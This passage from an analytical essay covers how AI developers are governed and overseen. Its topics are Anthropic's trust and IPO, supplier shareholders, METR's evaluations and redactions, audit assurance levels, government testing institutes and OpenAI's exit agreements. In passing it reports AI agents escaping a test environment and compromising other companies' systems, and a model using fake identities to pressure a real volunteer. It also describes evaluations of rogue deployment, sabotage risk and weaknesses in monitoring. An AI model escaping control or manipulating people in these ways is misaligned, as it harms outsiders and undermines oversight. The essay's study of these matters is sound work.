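The trust has five seats, one of which was vacant at the time of the listing. Existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote after notifying the nominating committee. Trustees serve one-year terms and can renew them without limit, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article that is based on the final prospectus and credits a bot as co-author. The founders helped choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

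Trustees hold no equity in Anthropic, as Anthropic (2026) stated when the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke joined the trust in July. They therefore gain nothing directly from a higher share price, but a trustee might still hope for a job at the company. In August 2026 Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left the trust to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. His move shows that a trustee can go directly into management, though not that he had been lenient as a trustee. A ban on such moves for several years would remove the temptation to be lenient in the hope of a job.

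The other trustees are Neil Shah, who runs a global health organisation, Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Anthropic says AI safety is one of the areas in which the trust should have expertise. None of the four trustees built a career in that field, although Stubbs has long experience of judging difficult scientific evidence. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. In Italy, the reform that made municipal auditors independent worked better when the auditors had more expertise. This suggests that the trustees need specialists who report to them and not only to management.

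Before the listing, a large enough majority of shareholders could change Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust without the trustees' consent. The trust's outside lawyers called this power a failsafe in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). The blog post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that outsiders could not tell how easily shareholders could use it. The trust's terms were still undisclosed in October 2026, according to *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a translated Wall Street Journal report.

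Anthropic published the trust agreement only when it filed for the listing. Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Stokel-Walker points out that changes to the structure need substantial agreement among several parties. Employees may be a useful check on the founders, but many are also shareholders, and at OpenAI nearly all employees sided with management against the board.

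Sharma (2026) explains in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* that outside shareholders can sue to enforce the trust agreement only if they have held at least 10% of the relevant voting shares for a year. They must also keep that stake throughout the case. If about a third of Anthropic's stock has no vote, a 10% share of the rest was worth roughly $90 billion at the offer price. By comparison, Engine No. 1 won board seats at ExxonMobil with a stake of about $40 million. Investors could combine their holdings to reach the threshold, but they would still have to recruit some of the world's largest funds.

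### Suppliers who own shares

After the listing, Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic's stock and Google 13.4%, according to Zinner. At the offer price, these stakes were worth about $200 billion and $190 billion. A 1% rise in Anthropic's value would earn either company nearly $2 billion, so the models of large shareholders predict that both would monitor Anthropic closely. But their Class N shares have no vote on general matters, so they have to influence it through contracts, private conversations or the threat of selling.

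Seven technology companies bought another $26 billion of non-voting shares alongside the public offering: Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and TSMC Partners. Five of them were already selling chips or computing power to Anthropic, directly or through partners. Some of their contracts determine when Anthropic can draw financing or what happens if it fails to pay rent. Zinner notes that holding these contractual rights doesn't show that a supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

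For a supplier that owns shares in its customer, sales can matter much more than the shares. Broadcom bought about $1 billion of Anthropic stock. If better oversight raised Anthropic's value by 1%, Broadcom would gain $10 million on those shares. If the same oversight delayed $1 billion of equipment orders at a 30% margin, it would delay $300 million of Broadcom's profit. The margin and the size of the delay are invented, but the comparison shows why a supplier with a small stake may want its customer to keep expanding even when other shareholders would prefer caution.

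Anthropic's commitments give suppliers a strong interest in its growth. About $70.7 billion of payments fall due in the 12 months after September 2026, and total commitments are roughly $900 billion over a much longer period. Sharma suggests that directors ask what a 90-day launch delay would cost. If the payments are spread evenly, about $17 billion would fall due during those 90 days. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from its share sales, so it could afford one such delay. Repeated delays would be harder to manage because the company ordered its computing capacity expecting rapid growth.

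Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that investors who have paid for rapid growth will not let AI companies slow down. Anthropic's structure is partly an attempt to prevent this. The company warned investors that its decisions could conflict with their financial interests even in the long term, according to *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. People who bought shares after that warning will find it harder to complain that they didn't expect caution. However, the founders who decide whether to be cautious also signed the contracts that make delay expensive.

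### Can guardians defeat their own purpose?

In a 2026 paper, *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, the Harvard legal scholars Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter argue that "guardians", people appointed to protect a company's mission, can harm both its investors and the mission. By their count, only the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic have given guardians power over investors.

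When the consumer goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that would protect the brand's social mission and choose its own successors. In 2021 that board announced it would not renew the licence of the company's Israeli partner. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and several US states sold Unilever shares. In 2022 Unilever overrode the board and gave the Israeli partner permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controlled, which the directors had tried to prevent. Unilever later separated its ice cream business from the rest of the company.

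Fried sees the same pattern at OpenAI. The directors tried to remove a chief executive they did not trust, but he kept his job and they lost their seats. Prominent safety researchers later left. "It seems like overall safety has been harmed," Fried told Gioino. Fried and Reiter note in their paper that Sutskever and Murati both went on to found AI companies without a board of guardians.

The losses to Unilever's shareholders from the dispute are hard to measure. Gioino reports that the company's shares fell 8% in the first week and more than a fifth over six months. But Unilever also lowered its profit margin forecast in that first week, and in January 2022 investors reacted badly to its attempt to buy a large consumer health business, so the dispute can't account for the whole fall.

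The claim about OpenAI's mission depends on what would have happened if the directors had done nothing. Altman would have stayed in that case too, and the safety researchers might have left anyway. The directors did lose the chance to use their power later, perhaps over a more dangerous model. But guardians who never act for fear of losing their seats give the public little protection. OpenAI also still has formal guardians, since its nonprofit controls the commercial company and has a committee that can halt a release. Fried doubts that this committee is any better constrained than the old board, though he doesn't expect it to do anything drastic soon.

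Fried preferred Anthropic's arrangement because, at the time, a large majority of investors could end the trust. He expected trustees to back down before investors used this power. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* treats the same rule as a weakness. Which view is right depends on whether reckless trustees or reckless investors are the greater danger. Trustees are most useful when a safeguard would protect outsiders but hurt shareholders, but such a conflict also gives investors a reason to remove them.

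The listing changed this balance. Public investors can't outvote the founders, so they need the founders' help to use the power that Fried relied on. The trustees now have more protection from impatient shareholders but not from the people they are supposed to oversee. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Ortutay that the trust could hold Anthropic accountable only up to a point. But he expected the listing to help, because public companies have to disclose more and answer investors' questions. The publication of the trust agreement is an early example of this disclosure.

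### Shareholder votes on AI

Shareholders of listed companies can propose resolutions at annual meetings. Most resolutions about AI ask for a report or a new committee, and boards can usually ignore a resolution even if it passes. The investment firm Arjuna Capital asked several companies to report on the risks of false information produced by generative AI. Its proposal received about 21% of the vote at Microsoft in December 2023, and about 18% at Alphabet and 17% at Meta in 2024. A 2024 proposal at Amazon for a board committee on AI received about 10%.

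The vote totals at Meta and Alphabet understate support among ordinary investors. Mark Zuckerberg controls about 61% of the votes at Meta. If he voted against the proposal, the 17% in favor came entirely from the remaining 39%, so more than two-fifths of the votes held by other shareholders supported it. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, control about 51% of its votes, and the same calculation puts support among other shareholders at more than a third.

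Founder control does not explain the heavy defeats of the proposals at Microsoft and Amazon, where no founder has a majority of votes. Fund managers may have thought the reports unnecessary or doubted that they would make the shares more valuable. Few of the fund managers surveyed by Edmans and his co-authors had supported social or environmental proposals that they expected to lower a company's value even slightly.

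Meta's founder can ignore the other owners, and for years the company resisted activist shareholders who used its annual meetings to raise concerns about children's safety. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims on the subject, according to The Jerusalem Post. Harm to outsiders had become a cost to shareholders, as the activists had warned it might. But the settlement came long after the harm, and nobody can tell whether the reports the activists requested would have prevented it.

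Founders with special voting shares can also resist pressure to take more risks, and their investors have not done badly on average. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter on US technology companies that went public since 1980. Companies with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. Investors may accept weak voting rights when a company looks especially promising, so the figures don't show that founder control caused the higher returns. They also don't measure harm to anyone outside the company.

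At Anthropic, no shareholder resolution can pass a general vote if the founders' share is voted against it. A resolution with strong support from other investors could still embarrass the company and show the trustees that shareholders were worried. But its sponsors would need to know what to ask about, and a shareholder who reads only the published reports may not have heard of the most dangerous model.

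### Share prices after AI incidents

If investors punish unsafe conduct, a developer's share price should fall when a serious incident becomes public. There is little clean evidence on this because OpenAI and Anthropic were private during most of the important cases. When OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and compromised another company's systems between May and July 2026, neither company had publicly traded shares whose price could show how investors reacted.

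Share price reactions at listed companies are hard to interpret. Alphabet's shares fell more than 7% in one day in February 2023, after an advertisement for its chatbot Bard contained a factual error. They fell about 4% in February 2024, during a controversy over historically inaccurate pictures from its Gemini model. In both cases investors may have worried mainly that Alphabet was falling behind its competitors. A fall for that reason might encourage managers to release the next product sooner.

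Microsoft's shares fell nearly 2% on the day OpenAI dismissed Altman. They rose about 2% the following Monday, after Microsoft announced that it would hire him, and closed at a record high. Traders apparently cared about who would employ OpenAI's best people. They had no evidence for judging whether the directors' complaint was justified.

Even investors who take safety seriously might not move the share price noticeably. If an incident persuaded them that the chance of a disaster that would make Anthropic worthless had risen by one percentage point, they should lower their valuation of the $1.4 trillion company by about $14 billion, or 1%. Its shares had moved about 7% from the offer price by the end of their first week, and a researcher would need many similar incidents to separate a 1% effect from ordinary trading. The calculation also leaves out any damage to other people beyond the company's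 own value.

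## Outside evaluators working inside AI developers

Shareholders and trustees can object only to dangers they know about. Apart from a developer's own staff, outside evaluators are best placed to discover those dangers. The best-documented example is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, which has tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic since 2023. METR publishes many of the terms it works under, so outsiders can see how they have changed.

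METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluations of AI models between March 2023 and September 2026. METR carried out 12 of them in partnership with the developer, either OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three covered models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba that anyone can download, so METR didn't need permission. When a model runs only on its developer's computers, an evaluator has to wait for the public release or ask for access.

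### Permission to test and permission to publish

METR's early work led some people to think it was auditing AI companies. In a statement quoted in the forum post *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said that nobody should think it had audited GPT-4 or Claude, and called its tests of those models "informal pilots". It added that it had never claimed to provide meaningful oversight.

Under some early arrangements, METR had to submit its reports to the developer for approval before publishing them. This gave the developer more power than a right to redact, because it could block the whole report, whereas redaction may remove only a number and leave the criticism in place. The evaluator knows this when writing the first draft, and readers of the approved version can't tell what an earlier draft contained.

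In October 2025 METR published its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which checked Anthropic's argument that the risk of sabotage by two of its Claude models was very low but not negligible. Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts of its report, so METR could judge whether the missing passages would have changed a reader's mind. METR acknowledged that its methods would not be reliable against a developer that tried to game the review.

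Anthropic again shared an unredacted report with METR, whose March 2026 review found most of the evidence clearly presented (METR, 2026). Two months later, METR was much more critical of a report in which Anthropic assessed the risks of AI systems automating AI research, relying partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and that the survey was weak evidence because of its sample size and how it framed the questions.

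The same report contained no specific redactions for METR to comment on, but it relied heavily on internal tests and survey results that Anthropic only summarised. METR states in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it did not examine whether leaving this evidence out was appropriate. Unlike a blacked-out paragraph, evidence that a company never puts in its report gives readers no sign that something is missing.

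### Four companies and a silent exit

Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR ran a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR wanted to know whether AI agents working inside these companies could start running without anyone's knowledge or permission, which it calls a "rogue deployment". Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including some that customers and journalists had never seen. METR could also read the models' raw reasoning and private information about how staff used and monitored AI.

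METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public facts METR could release. METR then wrote one public report on all four, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. It concluded that the companies' agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them highly robust. The companies had no right to approve this report. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits after reading their comments.

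METR also described the arrangement's weaknesses. A company could leave silently at any point before it approved the release of its information. It could also have facts about itself removed or made anonymous, and METR disclosed these changes only when it judged the missing facts highly relevant to its conclusions. Several interesting supporting details were removed without any note in the text.

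METR's wish to keep good relations with the companies influenced its decision to offer the silent exit and how hard it resisted redactions. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment.

These admissions are direct evidence that dependence on access affects an evaluator's work. In Gujarat, researchers had to repeat auditors' measurements to discover how far dependence on clients had distorted them, whereas METR volunteered its account. An organisation also has little reason to invent weaknesses in its own report. But the admissions don't show how large the effect was. A careful editor would cut a weak and marginal claim about anyone. It would be more worrying if METR had kept equally weak claims that flattered the companies, and its account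 doesn't show whether it did.

The silent exit can distort a report even if every sentence in it is true. Suppose five companies join an assessment and one leaves after the evaluator finds a serious problem. The published report then covers four companies without serious problems, and readers conclude that the industry is doing well. METR's report names four participants, but readers would have no way to know if a fifth had silently left. The option to leave also gives a company that stays bargaining power, because an evaluator who insists on one embarrassing sentence could lose everything else the company has shared.

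An evaluator may hold back even if it cares only about informing the public. Suppose it can report ten important facts a year with access to a developer, and only two without. It has one more criticism, as important as any of the ten facts, that would annoy the developer. If publishing it raises the chance of losing access for a year by more than one in eight, the public can expect to lose more than one fact (8 × ⅛ = 1) in order to gain one. The evaluator therefore keeps quiet without the developer having to threaten it. But the evaluator can only guess how the developer would react, and if it overestimates the risk, it may withhold a criticism that was worth publishing.

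### Desks inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring outside evaluators into the company. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators received company equipment and a place to work, and that Anthropic can require some redactions. However, Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company cannot veto what they publish.

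By then METR had been working at Anthropic for two months on a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The table compares the terms of that study with those of earlier studies.

| Arrangement | What METR could examine | Who could remove information | Who could stop publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some early evaluations | The model being tested | The developer, through its right of approval | The developer |
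| Pilot, February to March 2026 | Internal models, their raw reasoning and private company information | Each company, for information about itself | No company, though each could leave silently and withhold its information |
| Study at Anthropic, August to October 2026 | Internal test scores, training records, staff interviews and a private risk report | Anthropic, for anything non-public | Nobody outside METR |

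METR does not accept payment for any of this work. It is funded mainly by donations, and it refuses gifts made by employees of the leading AI developers or at their direction. Raising money does not seem difficult, since METR's *Updates* reports commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. However, the developers do give METR a significant number of free tokens, the units in which they charge for using their models. Donors could fund the purchase of tokens instead, but they cannot provide access to unreleased models.

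### How much faster is Anthropic's research?

METR published the study on 5 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks. The evaluators held about fifteen interviews and examined records of test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try unreleased models itself, and in that respect its access was narrower than in the pilot.

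The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into a single score. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025.

The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covered only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed other assumptions, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. When it included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. This might mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models were less tuned to the tests than its rivals' models.

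METR also considered the interviews and evidence that it could not publish. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on tasks with clear goals. They would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

It is harder to say how much of this acceleration AI caused, but METR guessed about 80%. On a simple reading, Anthropic would have sped up by about a fifth without AI, instead of doubling its pace. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, but Anthropic's staff disagreed about the causes, and one researcher thought hiring had probably mattered most. In informal polls, staff said the best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their work. METR gave these answers little weight because a researcher who writes code twelve times faster may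 still have to wait for a long training run.

The central estimate reached the public on the day of publication, when Scripps News carried an Associated Press story, *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). Its summary said that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. Anyone could repeat this estimate, which came from half a year of specialist work, but few readers could judge how reliable it was.

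### Evidence that readers cannot see

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a warning that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended heavily on the missing material.

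METR also added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The table shows that METR left out estimates of how fast Anthropic's algorithms are improving, details of bottlenecks and forecasts, and some intermediate measurements. This is more informative than the pilot report, which omitted some details without a note.

The missing details bear on forecasts of AI progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR as finding no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, and argues that a simple projection puts fully self-improving AI less than a year away. Someone who doubts that projection would want to examine the evidence on bottlenecks. METR says much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, so another team might have read it differently.

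Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. The public has an interest in keeping such details secret, because they could help a less careful company build a dangerous model. But secrecy also protects Anthropic's profits, and outsiders can't tell which reason decided a particular redaction.

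Anthropic made that decision alone. A second evaluator or a public official could read the full text in confidence and report whether the redactions were justified. A UK parliamentary committee has asked to see the unredacted material. These committees can demand documents from people in Britain but have little power to compel a company in San Francisco.

Anthropic also prevented METR from learning how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had planned to check this, but according to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. The public lost this information even though nobody paid METR to look away, as a worker may pay his supervisor to do in the theory of collusion.

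### Two versions of the August report

METR's access also revealed a difference between what Anthropic told the public and what it wrote privately. In August 2026 the company published a risk report saying that AI had significantly sped up its research. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that the company did not yet believe its research was moving twice as fast.

Anthropic expressed less certainty in the private version. According to Brinsa, the central estimate there was just below two, and Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But the company also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

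A number just under two fits the public wording, so Anthropic had not published a false figure. But a reader of the public report could easily have assumed a number like 1.3, and would not have known that the company thought a number above two was plausible.

The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

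On 10 November, five days after METR published its review, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. The company said it based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Given the timing, the review may have had some influence, but Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and had its own reasons to update what it told investors.

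Journalists could have studied the August report for months without finding the private estimate. This is the clearest case so far in which privileged access to an AI developer produced a correction that diffuse scrutiny could not have. However, the correction took about twelve weeks. If models were improving at twice the old rate, they improved as much in that time as they previously would have in nearly half a year.

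An earlier outside review might have helped. Mowshowitz pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's trust had the authority to request one but had not done so.

### Friends, job offers and revocable access

Some critics doubt that METR can hold Anthropic to account at all. SE Gyges's essay *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (September 2026) bases its case on METR's staffing, the social ties between the two organisations, and Anthropic's ability to withdraw METR's access.

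Two months later, METR disclosed that a member of the team studying Anthropic had been discussing a job there, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without this conflict reviewed the person's work. These precautions are sensible, but they can't change the job market. Few people understand how the most advanced models work, and AI developers can pay them far more than most nonprofits can. An evaluator who never discusses a job with Anthropic may still wonder whether a harsh report would keep them from getting one.

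METR is also small for the work it has taken on. It lists about 25 technical staff and evaluates models from several companies besides Anthropic. Six people at one company are a large part of an organisation that size. If they spend months there, METR has fewer people to examine companies less willing to be examined.

Anthropic can end METR's access, and METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect whether companies give it access in future. METR's answer to critics is that it takes no money from AI companies, discloses conflicts it can't remove, and tells readers when redactions matter. Anthropic's standard for evaluators also rules out operational dependence on the company. These rules deal well with money but do little about access, since an evaluator with desks and equipment inside a company depends on it operationally almost by definition.

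The best evidence of METR's independence from Anthropic is that it keeps publishing criticism of the company. In May it rejected the reasoning in one of Anthropic's reports, and Anthropic afterwards widened its access. In October it called the company's argument on another subject "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", where misalignment means that models have aims their developers did not intend. In November it suggested that the public report had understated how fast research was moving. An evaluator that Anthropic had captured would hardly have written all three criticisms.

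However, none of these criticisms was likely to do Anthropic much harm. In both autumn reviews METR agreed, at least as its best guess, that the risk from current models was low, so neither review gave the board a strong reason to delay a release. If METR concludes that a model worth billions of dollars is too dangerous to use, Anthropic will have a much stronger reason to restrict METR's access. Until a conflict like this happens, nobody can know whether the arrangement would survive it.

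A company can also avoid criticism by refusing outside evaluators. Anthropic's faults are public partly because it gave METR access. A developer that shares nothing may have worse faults and a better reputation, which makes other companies less willing to follow Anthropic's example.

### When the evaluator is also a business partner

Anthropic's outside evaluators include METR and SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks. The company is also in early talks with Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's agents compromised Hugging Face's systems earlier in 2026, which gave it unusual experience as an outsider harmed by AI. Irene Solaiman, who leads Hugging Face's policy work, told TechCrunch that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, EconoTimes reports.

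The largest arrangement is with the consulting company Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards from inside Anthropic. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. That could pay for many more evaluators than METR's $71 million.

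But Accenture also helps other companies adopt AI, and in December 2025 it formed a business group with Anthropic to bring Claude to its clients. A finding that Claude was dangerous could therefore hurt Accenture's sales. Accounting firms have had the same conflict. In 2000 Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for other services to the company, and it approved accounts that concealed Enron's debts. The Enron case is a good reason to keep evaluation separate from sales, though it does not show that Accenture will be lenient.

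Anthropic concedes that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to pay them. AI developers could pay into a central fund like the one in the Gujarat experiment, and someone other than the developers could assign the evaluators. But evaluators currently get access through developers' goodwill, and this arrangement would need something to replace it, such as a legal right of access.

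### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Miles Brundage and co-authors, proposed four "AI Assurance Levels" that describe how much confidence an audit can justify. The levels are meant to help readers tell a brief test from a thorough investigation. Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, had founded an institute to promote AI auditing.

Level 1 is an audit of particular AI systems over a limited time, with limited access, much like the outside testing that developers already allowed. Higher levels require more access and rely less on the company's word. Level 4 is continuous checking that could expose a developer trying to deceive its auditors. Governments might want this much certainty before relying on an international agreement about AI.

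METR's autumn study gave evaluators much better access to staff and documents than a typical model test does. But it ended after eleven weeks, Anthropic could refuse requests, and the company dropped one of the planned checks, so the study fell well short of level 4. It can reasonably be trusted to describe an honest company accurately, but not to catch a dishonest one.

Continuous checking would also show whether companies fix the problems that evaluators find. In 2026 a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors its internal AI agents and found several weaknesses. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected the system in use, but METR has not verified the fixes, according to Bot Mutiny.

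Brundage and his co-authors also want rules to protect auditors' independence, and a body that audits the auditors, because higher levels of access do not by themselves make an auditor honest. The precedent is in accounting, where the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed after the Enron scandal, created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect the work of firms that audit companies listed in the United States. An equivalent body for AI could read the evidence behind a redacted report, repeat part of the analysis and ask why the evaluator dropped a criticism.

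An outside inspector could also check whether evaluators protect what they learn. METR had two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. Such attacks give developers a legitimate reason to limit what they share, but developers would find it harder to use that reason as an excuse if an outside inspector had certified the evaluator's security.

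Tests can also endanger outsiders directly. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had used fake identities to pressure a real software volunteer during a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The institute said its investigations had found no evidence of real-world harm. But the volunteer had not agreed to take part, and an inspector of evaluators would have good reason to ask how the test reached that person.

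The main drawback is that an oversight body would need people who understand advanced AI, and AI developers and evaluators are already competing for them. The body could itself be captured if its inspectors hoped to work for the companies or evaluators they inspected.

### Pledges and legal duties

Most of these arrangements still depend on what developers agree to. In 2026 several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which, as Anthropic describes it, they pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. That description does not specify who chooses the evaluators, what they may see or who may redact their reports. A company could claim to have kept such a promise whether it hired a friendly consultant for a week or hosted METR staff in its offices for a year.

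California's disclosure law requires large developers to say how they use outside evaluators, but it does not require them to use any. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further. Companies may sign it as a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and those that sign its safety chapter agree to have independent evaluators test their most powerful models. They can skip this if a model is about as safe as one already shown to be acceptable, or if they searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. The second exception could apply more often if demand for evaluators grows faster than supply.

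The AI Act also lets the European Commission test a model itself or appoint experts to do so when it needs to check compliance or investigate serious risks. Developers can't cancel that power when they dislike a result, so an evaluator working under it would be much less likely to lose access for publishing a criticism.

### Government institutes

In the United States, the main government evaluator is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST reports that the centre has completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often give it versions with reduced or no safeguards so that testers can measure what the underlying model can do. In May 2026 the centre reached testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as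 White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

Taxpayers fund a government institute, so it doesn't need money from developers or donors. It can call on experts from other agencies, including people with secret intelligence about which attacks a hostile group is attempting. It also has much closer ties than METR does to officials with the power to act. In June 2026, a government directive forced Anthropic to suspend two models, whereas METR could only have published a warning.

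But the testing remains voluntary. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that President Trump's order of 2 June asked agencies to design a voluntary framework for working with developers before they release powerful models. An institute that relies on such agreements has to worry about access much as METR does, although a developer might hesitate to offend a government that could regulate it.

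Government evaluators also have aims other than protecting the public. NIST says one purpose of its agreements is to understand the state of international AI competition. An official who wants American companies to stay ahead of Chinese ones may be reluctant to recommend a delay. A change of president can also alter the institute's priorities. Donors can change METR's priorities, but METR has many donors.

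The public learns less from these institutes than from METR. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies on 4 August 2026 to discuss its framework for vetting models. Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that only a select group of companies would know what the unpublished framework contained. Some secrecy is sensible, since a published test of whether a model helps people build weapons could guide those who want to build them. But when the rules are secret, outsiders cannot tell if officials fail to apply them.

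Government and private evaluators can check each other's work only if they remain separate. The UK's AI Security Institute helps fund METR, and METR advises the European AI Office on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI. Sharing scarce expertise helps governments learn quickly, but a mistake in METR's methods could also spread to the officials who might otherwise have caught it.

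## Public pressure, rankings and disclosure rules for AI developers

On 17 May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI made departing employees choose between keeping their shares and keeping the right to criticise the company. Willison (2024) quotes the passage describing an agreement that banned them from criticising OpenAI for life. Even admitting that the agreement existed would breach it. Anyone who refused to sign could lose shares they had already earned, which were probably worth millions of dollars.

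In the theory of collusion, a company pays a monitor to keep quiet. OpenAI instead threatened to take back pay, which gives an employee much the same reason to keep quiet and costs the company nothing if it works. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost trust in OpenAI's leaders, refused to sign when he left that spring, although he expected to lose most of his family's wealth.

### OpenAI drops its exit agreements

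OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised the day after the report. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that he "did not know this was happening", according to Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Four days later Vox published leaked company documents. Business Insider reports that one of them, from April 2023, carried Altman's signature and gave OpenAI wide powers over former employees' shares. The signature made his account harder to believe, though he may not have read the terms. Another executive told staff in a leaked message that the clause dated from 2019, according to Neowin's *OpenAI reportedly threatened ex-employees of their vested equity if they criticize publicly*.

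Within a week of the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their shares and was releasing them from the ban on criticism. Former staff had supplied the facts, and readers could check the documents. OpenAI's managers could fix the problem immediately.

OpenAI also had almost nothing to lose by dropping the clause if it had never used it, and keeping it would have angered the engineers the company needed to hire and retain. The company would have resisted a demand to delay a valuable model much more strongly. Still, the reversal made later criticism easier. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking AI companies to let staff publicly raise concerns about risk.

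### OpenAI's plan to leave its nonprofit

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to end its nonprofit's control of its business. The nonprofit would become a shareholder with charitable projects in health care, education and science. Former employees, law professors and others opposed the plan in a campaign called Not For Private Gain, and a coalition of California charities asked the state to intervene.

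The campaigners could only argue against the conversion, but the attorneys general of California, where OpenAI is based, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, could have gone to court. Under Delaware law the attorney general represents the people a charity exists to benefit, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity" (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). This solves an important part of the free-rider problem, because one official with a staff and a legal duty acts for billions of people who each have little reason to get involved. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, hired outside lawyers and an investment bank to study the deal.

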